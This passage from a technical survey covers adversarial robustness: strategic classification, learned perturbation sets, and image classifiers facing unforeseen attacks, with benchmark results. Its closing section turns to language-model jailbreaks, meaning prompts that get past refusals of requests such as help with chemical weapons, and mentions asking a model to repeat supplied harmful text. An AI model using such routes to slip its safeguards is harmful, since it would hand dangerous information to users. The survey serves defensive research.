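If a defender can estimate the perturbation set U, they can use the methods for a known set. The estimate can come from records of people changing their own data, from pairs of original and altered inputs, or from the ordinary training set alone.

### How strategic changes differ from attacks

In strategic classification, as in the earlier admissions example, people change their data, or features, to get a better decision. A manipulation graph shows which changes they can make. Its nodes are all possible features, and an edge from x to x′ means that someone with features x can present x′ instead. U(x) contains x and every x′ that x has an edge to.

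In the standard model of strategic classification, people see the decision rule and give their best response, so those it rejects move to an accepted neighbour if they have one, and everyone else stays put. These people want the label 1 whether or not it is correct, while the attacker in the robust risk wants any wrong label. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) points out that people's moves therefore harm the learner only when the true label is 0.

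People's changes to their own scores can even help the learner. Suppose people with scores of 1 and 2 should fail, people with 3 and 4 should pass, and anyone can raise their score by 1. With a pass mark of 4, everyone gets the right result, because people with a 3 move up to 4 and people with a 2 can't reach it. No predictor is perfect under the robust risk, since a presented score of 3 may come from someone whose true score is 2 or 3.

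In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, Lechner and Urner (2022) treat it as harmful in itself when people who deserve to pass must manipulate their features to do so. Their strategic loss counts an example as an error if the rule mislabels x, or if it rejects x but accepts one of x's neighbours in the manipulation graph. This is the robust risk for an attacker who can alter only inputs with label 0, so the main learnability results for a known U carry over to a known graph.

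### What a wrong graph costs

Lechner and Urner measure the distance between two graphs by the decisions that would differ between them. For each hypothesis h in H, they take the probability that h rejects a random x and that x can reach an accepted input in exactly one of the graphs. The distance is the largest such probability.

Suppose people's true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, on a scale with no upper limit, and H contains every pass mark. People can raise their scores by up to 5, but the defender assumes a limit of 3. For a pass mark of t, the graphs differ only on people with scores between t − 5 and t − 3, so the distance is 0.02. If the defender instead assumes that people can add either exactly 5 or nothing, the distance is 0, because anyone who can pass with a smaller increase can also pass with an increase of 5.

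The published theorem bounds the strategic loss under the true graph by twice the loss under the assumed graph, plus the distance. The factor of 2 is unnecessary. If h mislabels x, the loss is 1 under both graphs. Otherwise the two losses differ only if x can reach an accepted input in exactly one graph. So for every h in H,

|loss under the true graph − loss under the assumed graph| ≤ distance.

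In the example, a pass mark with a loss of 1% under the assumed graph has a loss of at most 3% under the true one.

The distance doesn't involve labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. But a small error about how far people can raise their scores can produce a large distance. If everyone has a score of 50 and can raise it by up to 5 points, assuming a limit of 4.999 gives a distance of 1, because a pass mark of 54.9995 is within reach only in the true graph.

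Lechner and Urner choose a graph from a family of candidates using a random sample of people and the complete set of features each person could have presented. On the order of (D + log(1/δ))/ε² such records are enough to estimate every candidate's distance from the true graph to within ε, and the true graph need not be in the family. D is the VC dimension of a class built from H and the family, and is finite, for example, for linear predictors and balls whose radius depends linearly on x. However, ordinary records lack the complete feature sets this method needs, because they show at most what people did.

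### Learning the graph from single moves

In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), the learner needs to observe only one move per person. The paper assumes that the learner has a finite family of candidate graphs containing the true one, that no graph gives anyone more than k alternatives, and that some hypothesis in H makes no errors when people best-respond.

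During training, the learner sees a person's original features x and then announces a rule that accepts everything except x. The person moves to one of their alternatives, which the model assumes they pick at random. At the end, the learner chooses a graph and a hypothesis together so that:

1. The graph contains every observed move.
2. The hypothesis makes no mistakes on the observed people if they respond according to that graph.
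3. The graph gives those people the fewest alternatives in total.

The learner needs the third condition because a graph with too many edges never conflicts with an observed move. Suppose everyone starts at a and moves to b or c with equal probability, and the three candidate graphs allow moves to {b}, {b, c} and {b, c, d}. A single move to c rules out the first graph, and the chance that five people in a row choose b is 1 in 32. The other two graphs fit every observed move, although only the smaller one is correct.

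The MRERM rule for ordered candidate families instead chooses the largest set that fits the sample, but overestimating the set is not safe against best responses. The pass mark of 4 in the earlier example works only because people with a 3 can reach it. If they can't, that pass mark wrongly rejects them.

Minimizing the number of edges also limits the false ones. Suppose a random move falls outside the chosen graph with probability p. Each person has at most k equally likely alternatives, so the graph misses at most kp of them per person on average. If it has no more edges on average than the true graph, it has no more false edges than missing ones, and it is wrong about at most a fraction 2kp of people. For k = 10 and p = 0.001, this is 2%. The learner needs on the order of

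(d·log k + k·log|G|) / ε

people, up to further logarithmic factors, where |G| is the number of candidate graphs.

If no candidate graph is exactly right, the learner penalizes each graph by 2 for every observed move it misses and by 1/k for every alternative it allows, then chooses the graph with the lowest total. Apart from sampling error, the chosen graph can be wrong for up to 3k times as many people as the best candidate. For example, if k = 10 and the best candidate is wrong for 1% of people, the guarantee is only that the chosen graph is wrong for at most 30%.

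This method needs the same person's features before and after a change, and a training period in which the rule accepts almost any altered application. It can't learn moves that people never make during training. If an attacker chose b throughout training and saved c for later, the learner would prefer the graph without c. Cohen and colleagues note that people need not choose at random, as long as they choose the same way during and after training, but an attacker has no reason to do this.

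The best-response model is doubtful. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people manipulate their features even when they can't see the classifier. Lechner and Urner cite a 2021 argument that observed behaviour doesn't match best responses.

The method also suits only short lists of alternatives. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels in which each colour value can move by up to 8 steps in either direction, the number of alternatives, k, has 3,780 digits.

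### Learning while making decisions

In the online version, an adversary chooses the people, and every mistake counts from the start. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) reports that a majority vote over the remaining hypotheses can then make infinitely many mistakes, even if the learner knows the graph. Suppose someone at a deserves the label 1 and can move to b, c or d, and three hypotheses accept only b, only c and only d, respectively. The majority rejects all four inputs, so it rejects the person. This mistake eliminates none of the hypotheses, because each would have accepted the person after a move.

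Cohen and colleagues use a biased vote over weighted predictors, which accepts an input if at least a fraction 1/(2(k + 1)) of the total weight accepts it. If the vote wrongly rejects someone, less than this fraction of the weight accepted each of the at most k + 1 inputs within reach, so more than half of the weight rejected all of them and was wrong. If the vote wrongly accepts someone, the learner may find out only that a fraction 1/(2(k + 1)) of the weight was wrong, so the number of mistakes grows with k. For a known graph, it is at most on the order of k·log k·lit. Hutton and colleagues prove that on some problems even randomized learners make on the order of k·lit mistakes once the number of rounds exceeds lit·k².

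If the graph is unknown but the learner sees x before deciding, it also accepts any input that at most half of the candidate graphs let x reach. If someone moves from x to such an input and should have been rejected, the learner can eliminate at least half of the candidates. This adds only on the order of log|G| mistakes.

The number of mistakes depends heavily on when the learner sees the features. If it sees the original and altered features only after deciding, there are problems with n graphs and n hypotheses on which every deterministic learner makes at least n − 1 mistakes. For n = 1,024, that is at least 1,023 mistakes, although log2 n is 10.

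Ahmadi and colleagues' learner sees only the altered features. It runs many copies of an algorithm for known graphs. Each copy assumes one candidate graph and guesses in which rounds its algorithm will need correcting and what the original features are in those rounds. At least one copy guesses correctly. The learner combines the copies in a biased vote, as if people could use any edge that appears in any candidate. The mistake bound includes a factor Δ, which counts the alternatives in this combined graph, so a long list of very different graphs weakens the guarantee even if each graph is simple. For example, 100 candidates with ten different alternatives each can give Δ = 1,000.

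### Training a generator on altered inputs

For images, a defender may be able to collect pairs of original and altered inputs without being able to list the alternatives. In 2020, Wong and Kolter proposed to learn U from such pairs in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*. They used a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks trained together:

- The encoder looks at both images and produces a probability distribution over codes, which are short lists of numbers that describe the change.
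- The decoder takes the original image and a code and tries to reproduce the altered image.
- The prior network looks only at the original and predicts which codes are likely.

Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalizes differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's. The learned set U(x) contains every image the decoder produces from x and a code within distance ε of the prior's centre, measured in the prior's standard deviations. These codes again form a norm ball, but in the space of codes instead of pixels, so a small change in the code can add fog to the whole image.

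Wong and Kolter ask that the learned set contain a close approximation of each observed alteration, and that random draws from it produce observed alterations with high probability. A set containing every image would meet the first requirement, but the second discourages sets that are too large.

They prove that good training produces both. If the decoder's average squared error is s, a ball containing a fraction 1 − α of the encoder's codes must include at least one with error at most s/(1 − α), or the average would be higher than s. The remaining step is to find how large a ball around the prior's centre must be to include such a code. The required radius is

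ε = B·r + √(K1 + K2 + …).

Here r is the radius of a ball that contains a fraction 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. The K terms bound the mismatch between the two distributions in each dimension, and B approaches 1 as the mismatch disappears. The bound for the second property contains a factor that grows exponentially with the mismatch.

In the main experiment, they trained the generator on 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption applied to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The average mismatch was 69.3, which makes the square root at least 11.8. They trained and tested classifiers with radii of at most 10.2, so the theorem doesn't cover those sets for an average pair. The evidence for those sets is the low reconstruction error on test images. The table shows the accuracy of several classifiers in percent. A radius of 3.9 covers half of the observed codes, and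 10.2 covers three quarters.

| Training method | Clean images | 12 known corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Altered images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
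| Adversarial training on an ℓ∞ ball | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

The learned set helped even without an attacker, and almost all of this benefit came from random samples. Adversarial training mattered mainly in the worst-case test. But the attack in that test searched the same learned set the classifier had trained on, so the last two columns don't measure robustness to the worst real corruption. The three new corruptions also came from the same broad categories as the known ones.

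A second experiment trained a network to identify materials in photographs of about 1,000 scenes, each shown under 25 lighting conditions. Adversarial training on the learned set gave a worst-case accuracy of 35.4% at the largest radius, compared with 27.1% for direct training on the altered photographs. But it lowered accuracy on the real lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%.

This approach needs many pairs that show the same input before and after an alteration. Wong and Kolter mention work from the same period by Robey and colleagues, who avoided pairs by translating images from one dataset to another. A generator trained on weather is unlikely to produce stickers on traffic signs, and neither theorem covers kinds of alteration that are missing from the data. Even for kinds that are in the data, the first property guarantees only an approximation, so a classifier may label the approximation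 correctly but the real altered image wrongly.

### A radius that depends on the other class

The remaining approach needs no altered inputs and starts from the observation that one radius rarely suits all the data. Suppose the inputs are 0 with label 1, 1 with label 0 and 9 with label 1. A radius above 0.5 makes the perturbation sets of the first two inputs overlap, although the third could safely move by almost 4 in either direction.

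*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) instead lets U(x) contain every point closer to x than to any input of the other class. In the example, the sets are everything below 0.5, everything between 0.5 and 5, and everything above 5. A predictor that gives each point the label of the nearest class is then robust and as accurate as any predictor can be. No predictor with the same accuracy can be robust on strictly larger sets around every input.

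Chowdhury and Urner independently proposed a similar definition in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) and published a fuller version as *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022). They show how badly a fixed radius can fail. For example, if two equally likely inputs have opposite labels and are closer together than the radius, the accurate predictor has a robust risk of 1, because the attacker can turn each input into the other. A predictor that always gives the same label has a robust risk of 0.5, so minimizing the robust risk means mislabelling half of the clean data.

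To apply the idea to a training sample, the learner measures the distance from each example to the nearest example with a different label, and draws a ball around the example with a radius of at most half that distance. Balls with different labels then can't overlap. In the sample where the points −3 and −1 have label 1 and the points 2 and 3 have label 0, the largest allowed radii are 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, in that order. MRERM would allow a common radius of only 1.5. The learner then adds random points from each ball to the training data, with the label of the ball's centre.

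If every input has a definite label, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the enlarged sample still approaches perfect accuracy on clean data. However, the sample size in this theorem contains the factor 3^n·n^(n/2), where n is the number of input dimensions. This factor is already 5.9 billion for n = 10, and images have thousands of dimensions.

With noisy labels, robustness also takes more averaging than accuracy. Suppose each label near an input is wrong with probability 25%. A vote of the five nearest neighbours is then wrong about 10% of the time, and an attacker can look for a place where it is wrong. With 101 neighbours, the vote is wrong for fewer than one group in a million. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that, for robustness, the number of neighbours must grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size. For ordinary accuracy, it can grow without limit at any rate, as long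 as the neighbours remain a vanishing fraction of the sample.

Histogram classifiers, which divide the input space into cells and predict the majority label in each, can fail no matter how much data they have. Some cells never contain clean data, so their labels are arbitrary, and an attacker can move inputs into them.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also tested two classifiers that weight training examples by their distance from the input. The data were artificial, and 20% of the labels were wrong, so the best possible accuracy was 80%. When the weights fell exponentially with distance, robust accuracy approached 80%. When they fell only polynomially, ordinary accuracy remained good but robust accuracy did not converge. Each measurement was an average over only three trials of 20 test points.

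All of this needs only clean labelled data and a distance measure, but clean data can't show what an attacker can do. In the two-world example, the method gives the threshold 0, the only one in the table that does badly in both worlds. The method can't account for attacks that bring an input closer to the other class, and which attacks do so depends on the distance measure. Under a pixel norm, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel may bring it closer to the other class, but the same shift could be small under a distance closer to human perception.

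## Do image classifiers resist attacks they were not trained on?

The real attacker may use a different perturbation set from the one a defender has assumed or learned from data. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) analyses this mismatch for a learner that has neither an oracle for the real attacker nor any record of its attacks. In experiments on image classifiers, training against one attack usually gives some protection against others, but very little against the most damaging of them.

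### Source and target threat models

The source threat model S is the perturbation set used in training, and the target threat model T is the one the classifier faces after deployment. If T(x) lies inside S(x) for every input x, the attacker is weaker than the learner assumed, so a low robust risk under S guarantees a low one under T. Dai and colleagues call the attacker unforeseen if T(x) contains everything in S(x) and more.

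Let L_N(f) be the expected loss of a classifier f when the attacker picks the most damaging input in N(x), and let L̂_S(f) be the average of the same loss on the training sample under S. The learner can measure only L̂_S(f) but cares about L_T(f). The difference between them has two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)].

The first bracket is the threat-model gap, and the second is the sample gap. The sample complexity bounds for a known U control the sample gap. Suppose a classifier fails on 10% of its training images under S, on 40% of new images under S, and on 95% of new images under T. The sample gap is 30 percentage points and the threat-model gap is 55. More clean images can reduce the sample gap but need not affect the threat-model gap.

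### Bounding the gap by feature variation

The bound treats a classifier as two functions in sequence. A feature extractor h turns the image into a list of numbers, and a second function g turns these features into a score for each label. The variation of h over a threat model N is

V(h, N) = average, over random images x, of the largest distance between h(x1) and h(x2) for any x1 and x2 in N(x).

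Suppose the loss changes by at most ρ times any change in the scores, and the scores change by at most σ times any change in the features. Then

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T).

For each image x, the worst input in T(x) and the worst input in S(x) both belong to T(x), so their features differ by no more than the largest feature distance within T(x). Their losses therefore differ by no more than ρσ times that distance. Averaging over images gives the bound.

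The robust risk has no finite ρ, because a tiny change in the scores can flip a label. The bound therefore applies to smoother losses such as cross-entropy, the usual training loss, for which ρ is √2. A mislabelled input has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so a low target loss limits the robust risk. For example, if the features are the scores themselves and the source loss and target variation are both 0.1, then the target loss is at most 0.24 and the robust risk is at most 0.35.

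The learner can't compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues link it to the source through an expansion function s, which must satisfy

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor in the class. It must also be increasing and shrink to zero as the source variation does. If such a function exists, a learner that reduces the variation over S also reduces the bound for T, even if it knows neither T nor s.

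This is a strong assumption about unseen attacks, because it requires any feature that barely moves under the source attack to also move little under the target attack. Suppose the source attacker can change only a picture's brightness, and the target attacker can also change its hue. A feature that measures hue and ignores brightness has zero variation over the source but not over the target, so no expansion function exists. The same problem rules out guarantees for ordinary training, where S(x) contains only x and every feature has zero source variation.

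For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists from an ℓp ball to its union with another norm ball, provided the extractor doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. For neural networks, they have only measurements. For each source, they measured the variation of 315 saved versions of ResNet-18, a standard network, and a line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. But they drew the line after seeing the points, and all the targets were ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls or unions of the two. They say it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks, and that the bounds can be loose.

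Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, dropped the requirement that the target contain the source. Apart from sampling error, their bound on the gap between the losses under two attacks adds how far each attack can move the scores from their clean values. They conclude that keeping the scores steady under a known attack should help against unknown ones. However, if both attackers may leave x unchanged, the known attack's term is unnecessary. The loss under the known attack is at least the clean loss, so the gap is at most the amount by which the new attack raises the loss above the clean loss. The remaining term depends only on the new attack, so some link between the two attacks, like the expansion function, is still needed.

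### Stronger search within the same set

Some tests of "new" attacks change only the program that searches the perturbation set, not the set itself. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a partial example. It lists 23 types of perturbation for testing networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but twelve of them come from running four attack programs in each of three norm balls, so those twelve count here as three perturbation sets. *MAPE* (2026) tests a defence against "unknown types" of attack that all stay within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

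A new attack program can still matter a great deal, because robust accuracy, the percentage of images that a classifier labels correctly under attack, is only an upper estimate if the program misses some perturbations. To avoid overestimates, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defences with AutoAttack, a collection of several attack programs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) reported results for RobustBench classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. For eleven of the classifiers, AutoAttack gave accuracies 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points below those from projected gradient descent (PGD). One of the strongest classifiers fell from 56.1% under PGD to 53.6% under AutoAttack. The better search therefore made only a modest difference for networks that had trained against attacks in an ℓ∞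 ball.

The difference can be much larger for other networks. A 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) tested DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels or attacks. Under PGD, its accuracy was 16.7% at a radius of 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. Such a small drop is suspicious, since a ball four times as wide contains far more perturbations. Two programs from AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to zero at every radius. In another of the paper's comparisons, accuracy was 74.1% under a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% under a search that followed the network's gradients.

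Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, has the same weakness. It replaces the pixel ball with a ball in a distance called LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people by comparing an image network's internal responses to them. One network was trained at radius 1 with a fast attack called Fast LPA. Under the slower and stronger LPA attack at radius 0.5, half the training radius, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was only 9.8%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that gives every image the same label gets 10% under any attack.

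### Attacks from outside the training set

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built the first version of the ImageNet-UA benchmark to test networks against different kinds of attack. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each network against one of eight attacks, and then measured how well the networks resisted the other attacks. Four of the attacks were new. In one, Snow, the attacker adjusts the brightness and direction of simulated snowflakes. Light snow chosen this way did more damage than heavy random snow. The other three add fog, cover the image with a striped noise pattern (Gabor), or change the image in the compressed form used by JPEG files.

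The benchmark compares a network's accuracy with the best accuracy that adversarial training achieved when it trained on the test attack itself. For one attack at six strengths, the score is

100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies).

A network that scores 100 therefore does as well as one trained for that attack, but it may still misclassify some images. The last column of the table averages the scores for six attacks: the four new ones, an ℓ1 attack and an elastic warping of the image. The ℓ∞ radii are in units of a 0-to-255 pixel scale.

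| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, radius 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, radius 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ radius 16 and ℓ2 radius 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training against norm balls helped against the other attacks, and ℓ2 training helped more than ℓ∞ training. But increasing the radius from 4 to 16 made the network better against ℓ∞ attacks and worse against the rest, so a developer who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have picked the wrong network. Training on both norms took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the average by only 0.2.

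The 2023 revision has nineteen attacks, eight of which form the main test on all of ImageNet. They include coloured polygons, pixelation and a wood-grain pattern. Kaufmann and colleagues also had people label the images, and the majority vote of four raters was right for 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the clean ones, so the attacks usually left the picture recognisable.

The networks did far worse. The average accuracy over the eight attacks was 1.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 10.0% after ℓ∞ training and 13.9% after ℓ2 training. Newer architectures scored higher, and a vision transformer with ℓ∞ training reached 25.8%. Its accuracy varied widely between attacks, with 52.6% under the JPEG attack and 8.1% under the polygon attack.

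Some networks that had never been trained on attacks also did fairly well. ConvNeXt-V2-large averaged 19.2%, although PGD in an ℓ∞ ball reduced its accuracy to zero, and DINOv2 had the highest average in the main comparison, 27.7%. Kaufmann and colleagues take this as evidence that resistance to unforeseen attacks differs from ℓ∞ robustness. However, the DINOv2 figure may be too high, because all eight attacks search with a form of PGD, which had overestimated this network's robustness in the ℓ∞ ball.

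Kaufmann and colleagues also found that changing the training data could improve the scores without any knowledge of the new attacks. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, which mixes training photographs with other pictures, raised the average accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained network from 41.4% to 47.4%. In a separate experiment, networks trained against norm-bounded perturbations on a generated dataset 1,000 times larger than CIFAR-10 reached about 51%.

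### What variation regularization achieves

The variation bound suggests a change to adversarial training. Besides the loss under the source attack, the network minimizes

λ × (largest distance between h(x1) and h(x2) for x1 and x2 in S(x)),

where λ controls how much this penalty counts. In the 2022 experiments, each target was the union of the source with a different attack, so it contained the source, as the theory requires.

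A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to resist ℓ2 changes of radius 0.5 classified 66.7% of test images correctly under these attacks. Its accuracy fell to 0.8% when the attacker could instead shift pixels slightly, which warps the picture. Training with the penalty raised these accuracies to 67.4% and 34.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Against an attacker who could pick the most effective tested attack for each image, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.3% to 11.8%. When the source was an ℓ∞ ball, it raised accuracy from 2.5% to 12.6%, but clean accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. Both results improve on ordinary adversarial training, but they are barely above the 10% accuracy of always predicting the same label. They also show only that the penalty helped against these attacks, whereas an expansion function would have to cover every network in the class.

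### Preparing for a larger set

A defender can also train against a set of perturbations that should contain most future attacks. Perceptual adversarial training does this without the collected examples of altered images that a learned perturbation set needs. Dai and colleagues note that its set, the LPIPS ball, contains a large part of the pixel, warping and recolouring attacks on which Laidlaw and colleagues tested their networks. Much of the networks' success against these "unseen" attacks was therefore against perturbations they had been trained to resist.

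The size of the ball affected accuracy. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent. In the "four attacks" column, the attacker can choose ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping or recolouring for each image. The last column gives accuracy against LPA at radius 0.5.

| LPIPS radius in training | Variation penalty | Clean | Warping | Four attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 86.6 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
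| 0.5 | Yes | 85.1 | 44.9 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| 1 | No | 71.6 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | Yes | 72.5 | 61.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

Doubling the radius greatly improved robustness to the four attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. The variation penalty gave most of that benefit at the smaller radius and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. Kaufmann and colleagues found smaller gains on the harder ImageNet-UA attacks. In a test with 100 classes, average accuracy was 25.0% after ℓ2 training, 26.2% after perceptual training and 29.5% after perceptual training with the penalty.

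If the defender has a list of likely attacks, it can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this in 2019. The MAX method runs every attack on each training image and trains the classifier on the most damaging result, much like the combined oracle for several perfect attackers. The AVG method trains on all the results equally. Maini, Wong and Kolter studied training against perturbations from unions of norm balls in 2020.

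Image classifiers are hard to defend even when the attacks are known in advance. In the 2025 experiments of Dai and colleagues, MAX training on ℓ2, ℓ∞, warping and recolouring attacks took 61 hours and produced a classifier that withstood the strongest of the four on 37.4% of CIFAR-10 images. AVG training reached 30.4% in 52 hours, and training on one randomly chosen attack per batch of images reached 30.8% in 13 hours.

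Training on several attacks sometimes helps against attacks not used in training. Kang and colleagues' joint training made almost no difference (the 0.2 points above). But in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, a network trained on several norm balls together with learned noise averaged 51.1% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for ℓ∞ training.

### Average and worst-case robustness

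An average over attacks can hide a weakness that any attacker would exploit. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranks 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks by both average and worst-case performance across nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 in all. The paper distinguishes between learners that know all the test attacks, some of them or none, and no network in the ranking falls into the first group.

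The scores again compare each network with one trained directly on the test attack. A network trained on three norm balls with extra data had the best average score, 67.8. A network trained on a single ℓ2 ball with a million synthetic images came close, at 65.4. But the best worst-case score was 3.3. Since no reference network can exceed 100% accuracy, each defence's accuracy fell to 3.3% or less under at least one attack.

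The two networks with the highest worst-case scores had both undergone perceptual training, one of them with the variation penalty. Their clean accuracy was about 72%, lower than that of most of the other networks. Further experiments with perceptual training suggested that common ways to improve a network don't raise its worst-case score. Extra data raised only the average score. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became more vulnerable to elastic warping.

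*Auto-ART* (April 2026), a literature review with a tool for testing robustness, still cited the finding that worst-case performance was below random guessing. Newer measurements, published by Dai and colleagues in 2025, agree with it. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one attack and tested them on twelve. Without a penalty, accuracy against the strongest attack on each image was 0.1% after ℓ2 training and 1.3% after ℓ∞ training. The best penalty in their main comparison raised this to 8.4%, still below the 10% that a classifier would score by giving every image the same label. Average accuracy over the same attacks was about 50%.

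### Updating a network as attacks appear

Initial training cannot cover every attack, so a defender may prefer to update the network when a new one becomes known. Dai and colleagues (2025) call the goal of such updates continual adaptive robustness. It limits the loss over all attacks known so far, with a looser limit during a grace period after each discovery and a stricter one afterwards. A defence should therefore give some protection against a new attack before training on it, recover quickly, and keep its protection against earlier attacks.

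Their method starts with adversarial training on one attack and then trains briefly on each new one. At both stages, it penalizes the largest distance an attack can move the scores from their clean values. In the main experiment, a CIFAR-10 network trained first on ℓ2 attacks and then on warping, ℓ∞ and recolouring attacks, in that order. "Replay" means that each update also used earlier attacks, most often those with the highest current loss. The table shows accuracy in percent.

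| Training so far | Method | ℓ2 | Warping | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | Best of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | No penalty | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| ℓ2 | Penalty | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| + warping | Replay and penalty | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 15.3 |
| + ℓ∞ | Replay and penalty | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.5 |
| + recolouring | Replay and penalty | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |
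| + recolouring | New attack only, no penalty | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |
| + recolouring | MAX, no penalty | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 |

The penalty made the most difference at the start, before the network was trained on any of the other three attacks. Without replay or a penalty, the network's accuracy under warping fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after its update for ℓ∞ attacks, and to 3.9% after the next update.

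Even with the better method, updating a network to resist one new attack can make it more vulnerable to the next. After the network learned to resist warping, its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 34.0% to 15.4%. The defender would not have noticed, because it didn't yet know about ℓ∞ attacks.

The penalty's main advantages over MAX updates are faster updates and early protection. Initial training took 17 hours with the penalty and 9 without it, but the last update took about 3 hours instead of 8. By the end, both methods had used about 27 hours, and the network with MAX updates did slightly better against the best of the four attacks. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, training from scratch on all four attacks did better than updating with the penalty. Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is best in general.

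### How closely the experiments match the theory

The experiments differ in what the defender is missing, so they correspond to different theoretical models.

| Experiment | What the defender has | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD replaced by AutoAttack, or Fast LPA by LPA | The right set but a weak search | Imperfect attacker |
| Perceptual training tested on warping and recolouring | A set meant to contain the true one | Prior knowledge of a larger set |
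| MAX training | Attack programs for every set | Combined attack oracle |
| Norm-trained networks tested on snow or polygons | Clean data and a wrong set | Unknown U with no access to the attacker |
| Updates after each new attack | Attacks that arrive one at a time | Repeated retraining against new attack programs |

The first group shows in practice why a guarantee against the training attacker implies little about robustness to a stronger one. But the snow and polygon tests don't confirm the impossibility theorems, because those theorems concern the worst possible U, and low accuracy in these tests may come from the architecture, the training or the lack of data. The partial success of ℓ2 training doesn't contradict the theorems either, because real attacks on photographs have more in common with each other than worlds A and B do.

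The positive theorems are harder to apply because most assume that some hypothesis in H has zero robust risk. MAX training used all four attacks, and the resulting network still failed on more than 60% of images. A much better network may exist, since human raters could usually still recognize the attacked photographs, although those attacks were designed to fool networks rather than people. Without a perfectly robust hypothesis, the mistake bound for CycleRobust no longer applies, and there is no fixed limit on how many new attacks can force an update.

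The rule for choosing among ℓ∞ balls of unknown radius has the same limitation, because clean data are enough only in the realizable setting. Developers of real networks have to choose the radius themselves. In the 2019 experiments, radius 16 worked best against ℓ∞ attackers, but radius 4 worked better against the other six.

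## How does the problem appear in language models?

An attack on an image classifier starts from a picture with a known label, but an attack on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can be written from scratch. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user types in) that gets the model to comply with such a request. Researchers have no agreed perturbation set for jailbreaks, so defenders have to rely on what they can learn about attacks.

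### Why jailbreaks have no agreed perturbation set

For images, U(x) must stay close to x because the correct label depends on the picture. Rando and colleagues point out that a jailbreak breaks a rule that applies to every prompt, which is that the model should never give out certain information. An attacker can therefore write any text, and there is no original from which to measure a distance. Attackers who have the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also change the model itself.

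If x is a plain harmful request and U(x) contains every text that might elicit the same information, then U(x) is defined by the outcome of the attack, so nobody can list it in advance. The set also includes trivial cases, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has supplied.

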